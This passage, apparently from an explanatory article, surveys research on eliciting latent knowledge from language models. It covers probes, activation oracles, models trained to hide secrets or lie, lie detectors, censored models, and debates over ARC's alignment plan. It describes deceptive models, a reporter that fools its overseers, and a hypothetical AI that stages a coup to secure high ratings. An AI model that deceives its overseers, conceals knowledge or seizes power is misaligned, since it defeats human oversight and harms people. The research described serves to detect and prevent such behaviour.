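But other features fit the pattern too. Suppose a prompt asks whether 17 × 3 is 51 and includes a character, Alice, who thinks it isn't. A probe that tracks the truth might give 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", for a loss of 0.01. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion would give 0.1 and 0.9, with the same loss. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that the method can pick out a character's opinion instead of the truth. This is a small version of ARC's problem, since what somebody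 believes can be just as consistent as what is true. It is easier in one respect, because the prompt states Alice's opinion and the model doesn't have to work out what would fool her.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including some that learn from labelled easy questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, pairs of solutions to school maths problems and added to each prompt a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the effect seems to depend on how prominent a feature is to the model. When the question was whether politicians' and commentators'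 statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

Learning from easy questions sometimes worked surprisingly well. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. However, on the factual statements, the same kind of probe followed politics instead of accuracy, and nobody would have noticed without the right answers.

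The methods were also poor at identifying questions that have no right answer. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, the methods scored the opinions about as confidently as the maths. Purely unsupervised probes also have the same loss if "true" and "false" are swapped, so in these tests the researchers picked whichever way round agreed better with the known answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses another form of consistency. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper shows the method's limits with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. When the method labeled which of two poems was better, it matched the preference no more often than chance, because nothing about the idea of a good poem leads a model to that preference.

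In the same work, language models far outperform people at guessing a blogger's gender from their writing. Models prompted with people's labels did not show their full ability. This comes closer to the human simulator, since the labellers make mistakes and the model has information they lack. But the researchers could check the answers against the bloggers' recorded genders, and the task involved no plan designed to deceive people.

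### Faulty supervisors and faulty sensors

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer wrongly when a prompt mentioned Bob. Probes could still recover the truth, which was somewhat encouraging. But the models' wrong answers followed a rule learned in fine-tuning, so they didn't depend on what would fool a person.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) presents a text version of a problem much like the vault's. A model learns to predict several measurements that are meant to show whether some outcome occurred. Sometimes every measurement is positive only because something tampered with them, and a detector has to find those cases. This tests the situation ARC worried about, in which the sensors are wrong and the model can predict what they will show. It doesn't test a reporter that answers in words, and the researchers had to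 invent forms of tampering that they themselves understood.

OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, published by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues in 2023, used a weak AI model in place of the fallible person. The researchers trained a weak model on a task, used its answers as labels for a stronger one, and measured how much of the difference between them the stronger model made up:

fraction recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

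The ceiling is how well the strong model does with correct labels. As a hypothetical example, if the supervisor scored 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling were 90, the student would have recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when supervised only by a GPT-2-level model.

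The student therefore did not fully imitate its supervisor, even though imitation would have fitted the labels better. It did copy some of the errors, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points out. It copied fewer if it first had unsupervised training related to the task, perhaps because this made the intended concept more prominent.

This is one of the better tests of whether training on mistaken labels produces an imitator, but there are two reasons for caution. First, one proposed explanation of the result is that training stops before the student learns to copy all its supervisor's mistakes. If so, more training would produce more imitation, much as the direct translator's advantage shrinks when people keep adding mistaken labels. Second, human mistakes may be much easier for a large language model to predict than a small model's mistakes, because the large model was trained on an enormous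 amount of human writing.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reduces the copying by training a network on a small set of correct labels to predict when the weak supervisor is right, then discarding the labels it rates as unreliable. This can help when people make scattered mistakes whose pattern shows up in that set, but ARC's hardest cases have no correct labels.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to hide something, so that the researchers know what to look for. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) began with a Taboo model, which gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they added two more models. One follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of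 letters and digits, but doesn't reveal the instruction. The other gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret. The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the opening of the reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model with the secret continue. A related technique had that model write the user's next message instead. With these methods, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. They worked much less well on the Taboo models, whose training had strongly suppressed one English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

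Methods that inspect a model's activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model can refuse to answer a direct question about its secret without first retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations. This matters for any reporter that reads activations. The methods worked better when the model was using the secret to answer an ordinary request.

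An earlier draft of the paper made these methods look much stronger. The researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on data about their secrets, which left obvious traces throughout the activations. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the advantage shrank. Deliberately training a model to have hidden knowledge can make that knowledge unrealistically easy to find.

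None of this tests the human simulator directly. These models were trained to deny particular facts, whereas the simulator gives whatever answer a person would reach from the evidence. And the secrets are things like "moon" or "female", which both the model and the auditor understand.

### Models that read other models

An activation oracle is closer to ARC's idea of a reporter. It is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions given to the other model. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to recover the words just before or after those whose activations it had received.

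The researchers then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models without further training. On the Taboo models, the oracles named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. On the encoded instructions, they scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best such method. Prefilling had scored well above that on the same instructions, but the oracles needed only one question, while earlier methods needed pipelines designed for each task.

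ARC's worry applies directly to this design. Training an oracle to recover text from activations gives it a way to read what the other model has read. It could then answer questions as any reader of that text would, without translating anything else the model knows. On most of its training questions, this would give the same answer as translating the model's knowledge. The secret-keeping tests do distinguish the two methods, because the secret word appears nowhere in the text, so an oracle that names it must have got it from the activations. This makes the 21 per cent more interesting than it looks, but it doesn't establish which method the oracle uses when either would answer the question.

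Later work has found other weaknesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check. The oracles had not been trained to express uncertainty. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces invented answers, but an oracle that imitates people would also give consistent answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes whether a concept is present in a model's activations from whether an oracle can put it into words. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activations.

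### Knowledge that censorship suppresses

Models with artificial secrets may behave differently from models that have become dishonest in some other way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural example, language models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models usually refuse to answer or make false claims, but sometimes they answer correctly, which suggests they have the information.

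The researchers had another language model write questions, selected 90 of them, and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted a fact as given if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 per cent of the facts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them.

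It is less clear that the model learned to be honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made its answers more truthful, though by less. Showing the models sixteen truthful answers before asking a question was among the best techniques, but filling the same space with random conversations gave much of the benefit. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the techniques may work by damaging the censorship. The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a related negative result. Models were fine-tuned on reasoning that ended in either true or false answers, then tested on the same 90 questions. Both kinds of training changed the models in the same way.

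Another successful technique was to put the question in a document that contrasts a censored AI with an "Unbiased AI" and have the model write the unbiased answer. This also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no technique removed every falsehood.

This is stronger evidence than an artificial secret that models can contain information that they don't report. But the information came from human writing and many people could confirm it, so a reporter that imitated a well-informed historian would also get a perfect score. The experiment shows that researchers can often move a model from one human point of view to a better-informed one, but the vault's owner needs information that no human has.

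Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, obtained broadly similar results with a varied set of dishonest models. The best methods they tried were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. In one honesty test that Anthropic describes, researchers ask a model a question in a neutral setting and then ask it again under pressure, for example after telling it to protect a client's reputation. The model fails if it contradicts its first answer. A human simulator could easily pass this test, since it would say what people believe both times.

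### Catching a lie

Researchers can also try to detect which of a model's answers are lies, without changing the answers. By one common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. To evaluate a lie detector, researchers therefore have to establish what the model believes.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found that earlier research had often not checked whether models trained to lie believed something other than what they said. They examined seven families of such models, all trained by other researchers, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned only to produce that sentence.

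They trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer, which makes the beliefs visible. One of them believes that the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée". When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it notes in its reasoning that she is female and that it should deny knowing, then says that it has no information. The model shows several of the signs that ARC listed for knowledge, including using what it knows to do better on another task.

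The researchers tested four detectors, first on models that a prompt had told to lie and then on the models trained to lie. One detector is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. The other three use the tested model's activations or the probabilities it gives to words. The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

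The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, two fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the third, a new probe that involves asking the model whether it lied, fell to 0.65. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning, which gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can only build tests from lies they already have some way to catch.

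Cooney and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. The published code set the threshold incorrectly, and after correction the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other tools.

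A probe can also score highly by detecting something other than belief. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a dataset in which a model withholds an answer it has shown it knows. On one Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowing the answer, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who get facts wrong, where a false statement may be part of the role. It warns of similar accidental cues.

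Other recent results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model never puts into words. To check models' denials that they had a hidden goal, the researchers removed the written reasoning, asked whether the model had responded truthfully, and filled in "Yes" as its reply. They then gave the activations to an activation oracle. Removing the reasoning matters because a future model might not write down its beliefs.

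Even a perfect lie detector might not expose ARC's human simulator. As in the Game of Life example, the simulator may not be hiding anything it has detected, so a probe trained to recognise the activity that accompanies lying would find none. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out that a different probe might still find the truth in the predictor.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing

ELK partly motivated *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which tells a model about its evaluator during training and later asks it to answer for a better evaluator. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted writing. When the training data included labels describing each slant and the model was later asked for unbiased writing, 64.8 per cent of its answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent without labels. The figure was 82 per cent for the original model, so the labels prevented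 about half of the decline caused by the slanted data.

The other experiment is closer to ARC's concern. A user proposes an answer to a simple addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to judge whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures how suggestible the evaluator is. The researchers varied s between 0.5 and 1.5 during training and told the model its value. After training, they told the model that s was 0.

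With these labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without them. The model learned to respond strongly to the labels in six of the nine training runs, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as the original model had.

The design makes success easier than it would be in the vault. An evaluator with s at 1.5 gives more reward for agreeing with a mistake than for correcting it, but one with s at 0.5 gives twice as much reward for correcting it as for agreeing. The training data therefore already included evaluators who rewarded the truth when the user was wrong, and the model only had to extend that pattern. To test whether a model would go beyond what its evaluators could see, researchers would have to exclude from the training data every evaluator who could recognise the mistake.

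## How much of the alignment problem does this cover?

An honest reporter would tell the vault's owner whether the diamond is still in the room. It would not choose goals for the vault's AI or make the AI pursue them. Christiano and colleagues still considered ELK one of the most exciting open problems in alignment theory because they thought it contained much of the difficulty of a larger plan.

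The plan mainly concerns outer alignment, which means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained AI pursues the intended goal, rather than only appearing to do so during training. ARC thought a worst-case solution to ELK could be part of a full solution to outer alignment and would probably help with inner alignment too.

### An AI that makes cakes

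ARC explains the plan with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it make delicious cakes. An AI called Cakey makes cakes and gets a score from 1 to 10 for each one. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake 10 forever.

ARC wanted the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, without training an AI to maximise cake scores. The trainers would use imitative generalisation to search for instructions that let a person, helped by AI assistants, make cakes as good as Cakey's. But the most useful instructions may be opaque. For example, the person may have to run a physics simulation that predicts how a cake will turn out but doesn't show what will happen to the people nearby.

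A solution to ELK would connect the simulation to concepts such as people being alive. The person could then score predicted futures by asking plain factual questions about them. ARC suggested giving higher scores to futures in which people are safe, have many options open, and can decide later what they want to achieve. Another model would learn to imitate these scores, and the trainers would use that model to reward a new AI.

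Suppose one plan earns a 10 because the cake is excellent, and another earns a 10 because an armed guard stands behind each taster. Both plans count as equally good in Cakey's training. Under ARC's scheme, the person asks whether anyone is threatening the tasters and gives the plan with the guards a lower score.

ARC thought the same procedure could replace any reward based on consequences. It acknowledged many potential problems at every step, but after exploring many of the more obvious hard cases, it believed that much of the difficulty lay in the translation. The plan was rough, and its other steps would still have to work. If somebody solved ELK, and the search, the scoring and the final training each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have only about a 50 per cent chance of success.

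Christiano qualified the aim six months later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought there was probably no reward usable in ordinary training that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about rewards that get smarter alongside the AI they train.

### Why plain facts might be enough

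Even with a perfect translation, scoring a future seems to require judgements of value as well as facts. The obvious question, "How good are the consequences of this action?", goes far beyond the narrow questions ARC wanted a reporter to answer. Answering it may also require concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

ARC's answer was to let people defer the hard questions. Suppose an AI is considering whether to lock its owner's door tonight. Each choice leads to a slightly different version of the owner tomorrow. The owner only has to judge what happens to them over the next 24 hours and decide which of these future selves they would rather trust. An honest reporter helps by confirming that the future selves are as they appear.

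The chosen person then chooses somebody to trust next, and so on. People would usually choose their own future selves, but they could choose somebody wiser. After many steps, the people deciding may understand questions about the distant future that the owner cannot. All of this can happen within the AI's forecasts, so it can inform a decision today. ARC offered this scheme to illustrate why narrow questions might suffice, and did not claim that it was precise or necessarily desirable.

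Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, gave a related reason in the discussion after ARC announced it. He said the world might become strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. Clear answers to narrow questions would, in his view, let people reward AI systems for keeping people's immediate surroundings understandable while people think.

Tracing how something came about can also help with borderline cases. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. People might disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry, but they can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant whose ancestors go back to before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history. Even if people can't understand how the AI made it, the reporter can indicate that the process was beyond them.

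Christiano argued in a talk that getting a model's knowledge in only the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. One weakness in this argument is that an AI could gradually change what people want while they remain safe and healthy. ARC recognised that human growth could go wrong in a vast number of ways without looking wrong, and discussed this concern separately. In the door example, each day's choice might seem reasonable even though the choices together lead to an outcome the owner would have rejected at the start. A reporter could list the conversations that changed the owner's mind, but there may be no clear answer to whether they amounted to manipulation.

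### Help with deceptive models

Even with a good reward, training might produce a deceptive model that earns high rewards because it wants to be deployed, then seeks power afterwards. ARC expected that the techniques needed for ELK would probably apply here too, because both problems involve finding a penalty that favours an honest model over another model with the same training loss.

A human simulator and a deceptive agent are similar, but that doesn't mean one penalty would work for both. Many of ARC's penalties are meant to exploit particular differences between translating a predictor's beliefs and imitating a person. A deceptive agent may know exactly what people mean and be able to translate easily, so those differences might not help identify it.

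*ELK shaving*, a sceptical forum post, asks how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people in the first place. One difference is that the trainers reward the reporter only for answering questions, so the system that chooses plans doesn't have to be honest. The trainers still have to make the reporter honest, and ARC never assumed that asking it to be honest would be enough.

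*Two challenges for ELK* raises the separate difficulty of distinguishing an AI's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a predictor might represent a theft only to rule it out. A reporter that mistook this representation for a belief would give a false alarm, even though it was reading the predictor and not imitating people. ARC's informal signs of knowledge should exclude this case, because the forecast doesn't depend on the theft having happened, but nobody can yet check for these signs reliably.

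Christiano and colleagues did not claim that ELK covers the whole alignment problem. They left aside the complexity and incoherence of human values, the nature of agency, decision theory, and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. They expected some of these problems to come up in work on ELK, and thought the problems would be easier to solve once a concrete situation required a solution.

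### What the odds mean

In December 2021, Christiano gave odds of about 50 per cent that worst-case ELK can be solved and 25 per cent for major progress within a year. By major progress he meant something that would qualitatively change his and his co-authors' picture of the problem. His co-authors held different views on the odds.

The 50 per cent is ARC's estimate of the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, whether or not ARC or anybody else finds it. It is not the chance that AI will turn out well, because people might manage without such a solution, or might ignore a perfect reporter. ARC lowered its estimate to about one in three after its contest. Christiano's more recent figure of 10 per cent isn't a further revision, because it concerns the most ambitious goals of ARC's current programme.

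Christiano and colleagues thought the work would be useful even if no worst-case solution exists. A clear account of how a method could fail helps experimenters decide what to measure. A list of alternative methods helps developers respond quickly if their usual training stops producing honest answers.

### A sudden jump in ability

Soares argued in a 2022 post that ELK, like most alignment research, does not address the hardest part of the problem. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start extending to many new areas at once, but whatever made it behave well will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He warned that he might be misrepresenting ELK.

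His first concern is that the new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Evolution shaped the human brain, but people developed most of their technology through culture, with little genetic change. If an AI improved in a similar way, trainers might find bad behaviour but be unable to correct it quickly through further training.

Soares also expects the AI's concepts to change too fast for the reporter. He imagines a scientist who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode what the animals see. The method continues to work as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the method is of little use for understanding its thoughts about topology. A reporter that kept up would itself need to be very capable, and the trainers would have to keep it honest through the same change. Soares thinks a highly capable AI that reliably told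 the truth would be an enormous advance, but he sees nothing in ELK that would produce one.

Christiano replied in the comments that this account was too vague to test, and asked what computations the AI would be performing. He had considered several possibilities, including an AI that searches for plans internally and one that redesigns its own way of thinking. Some posed real problems, but none looked fatal to him. He expected trainers to update the reporter alongside the model, rather than build one to interpret a finished model with unfamiliar concepts, so at each step they would only need to adapt a good reporter to a small change in the model. He also thought that an AI that was already aligned would try to stay aligned as it found new ways to think.

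This is a good answer for changes that happen during training, but a weaker one for knowledge a model builds up while running, because ARC had only rough ideas about how to handle learned optimisation. In a later discussion, Christiano agreed with another critic that a model working with outside tools, even just pencil and paper, could think in ways the model alone does not. He accepted that such a system might take power from people without the model representing that fact, in which case a reporter that read only the model's internal state would have nothing to translate.

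Yudkowsky's verdict is harsher. *ELK shaving* quotes him as saying that Christiano's complicated schemes have "no chance of working in real life" before DeepMind destroys the world. This is partly a claim about how little time is left. In a discussion with Shah in late 2021, he also argued that people are optimistic because they describe future AI too abstractly. He thought that if they imagined an AI issuing instructions to place trillions of atoms, they would see that nobody could check what the instructions would do.

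ELK starts from the same difficulty, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people can solve it. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. He also agreed that a model trained on examples of kindness would more likely imitate the process that produced the examples than become kind. But he thought Yudkowsky inferred too much from his failed attempts, because society had put very little effort into alignment and nobody yet knew how hard it was.

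### Finding the concepts first

Wentworth wants a theory of how minds represent the world before anybody relies on a reporter. Commenting on Soares's post, he said he spent most of his time studying how thinking systems come to represent abstractions, and how those representations correspond to structures in the world. He wanted tools that keep working when a network's design or concepts change, and that connect what they find to things people can identify. The theory would also have to guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypasses the parts people understand. Soares doubted this research would succeed but thought it did address the hard problem.

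Wentworth also disagreed with ARC about method. Christiano recommended that researchers find the hardest problems they can describe concretely and work on those. Wentworth objected that the hard part may be finding the right description. He argued that researchers who notice similar failures in many schemes should look for what the failures have in common, even before they can state it precisely.

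Christiano replied that "concrete" doesn't mean "formal", and that ARC looks for such patterns too. He compared ARC to a cryptographer who, after finding that an attacker can intercept messages, builds better ways to distribute keys. A critic might say that the real problem is that security is hard, but that wouldn't help the cryptographer decide what to do next. Christiano did not think the sharp left turn came from such a pattern, because existing schemes fail for more basic reasons.

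The two programmes are compatible, because shared concepts would make honest translation easier. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that it is very unclear whether AI systems will understand the world in alien ways, and that they might learn much of how to think by predicting people.

### Ordinary training and weaker helpers

Christiano and colleagues found that people who were generally optimistic about alignment expected either that ELK would be easy or that they could manage with weaker AI systems until somebody solved it. They had met nobody who thought ELK was a real problem but that it was acceptable never to solve it. In their example, an AI is building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people can't tell whether the factory makes tiny drones designed to kill everyone.

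Shah is among those who put more trust in ordinary training. In the 2021 discussion, he thought there was a substantial chance that AI systems would end up with goals good enough to avoid catastrophe without much special effort. He planned to make human oversight as powerful as possible, so that it could detect problems in both an AI's behaviour and its reasoning. He thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. He found the comparison with evolution unconvincing, because natural selection involved no attempt to make people care about spreading their genes, whereas developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it.

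Christiano made a similar point against Yudkowsky, arguing that animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. It seemed plausible to him that this would break down only far beyond current human abilities.

Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, might also make ELK easy. Soares supported this research but thought it would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded extraordinarily well. The tools would have to work on difficult concepts after a jump in the AI's ability, people would have to understand the AI deeply enough to direct it, and its design would have to make that possible. Christiano also thought interpretability was hard, but he thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about how much people could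 come to understand and how they could use that understanding.

ARC replied to optimists that a worst-case solution would mean not having to rely on hope, which matters most if AI progresses quickly or people's response is uncoordinated. But Christiano also wrote that "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds." His research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he did not claim that these are the most likely.

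The argument for weaker systems starts from the fact that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Christiano thinks this holds in almost every field of research and development. Developers could train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them into large projects. He expects that systems that can double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, and thinks they could give meaningful help before they become catastrophically dangerous.

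Yudkowsky rejects this plan because he thinks any AI able to do such powerful work would already be dangerous. Soares made a similar objection to dividing the work among many narrow systems. He expected that either the systems would be too weak to matter or one of them would be general enough to raise the whole alignment problem again.

ARC responded with the more modest goal of learning how far people can trust methods such as debate, and especially when it is unsafe to train an AI on the final result of a subtask instead of on steps that people can follow. For example, a system rewarded whenever its designs pass inspection might learn to fool the inspectors. Research on ELK could also make it easier to hand alignment work to AI systems, because people would already know something about what a solution requires.

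Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work lacks good feedback and is too weakly connected to real risks. ARC shared much of this concern, but feared that by the time models were capable enough to test the hardest problems, developers might need solutions almost immediately. Holden Karnofsky, who had commented on a draft of ARC's ideas, took a similar view in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He considered experiments among the best ways to learn how hard alignment will be, but worried that some technical problems might be very difficult to solve by trial and error alone.

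### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes concern factual questions that researchers can investigate, including whether networks use human concepts, whether reporters imitate people in practice, and whether AI systems can help with alignment before they become dangerous. The evidence has grown since 2021 but remains mixed, as the recent experiments with censored models and lie detectors showed. The research group EleutherAI still says on one of its pages that ELK seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment.

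Other disputes are about what a solution must guarantee. Suppose two researchers agree that ordinary training has a 90 per cent chance of making any given powerful AI honest. One thinks this is enough if developers also monitor the system. The other replies that if ten developers each build one, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are honest is about 35 per cent. If the systems all succeed or fail together because they use the same training method, the chance is still 90 per cent. Researchers could find evidence of how closely the failures are linked, but that wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept.

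ARC's worst-case standard is close to one extreme, and Shah's approach could succeed in practice without meeting it. A method that met ARC's standard could still not satisfy Soares, because ARC's problem is about what a trained model knows. He expects the most dangerous abilities to develop after training has stopped shaping them.
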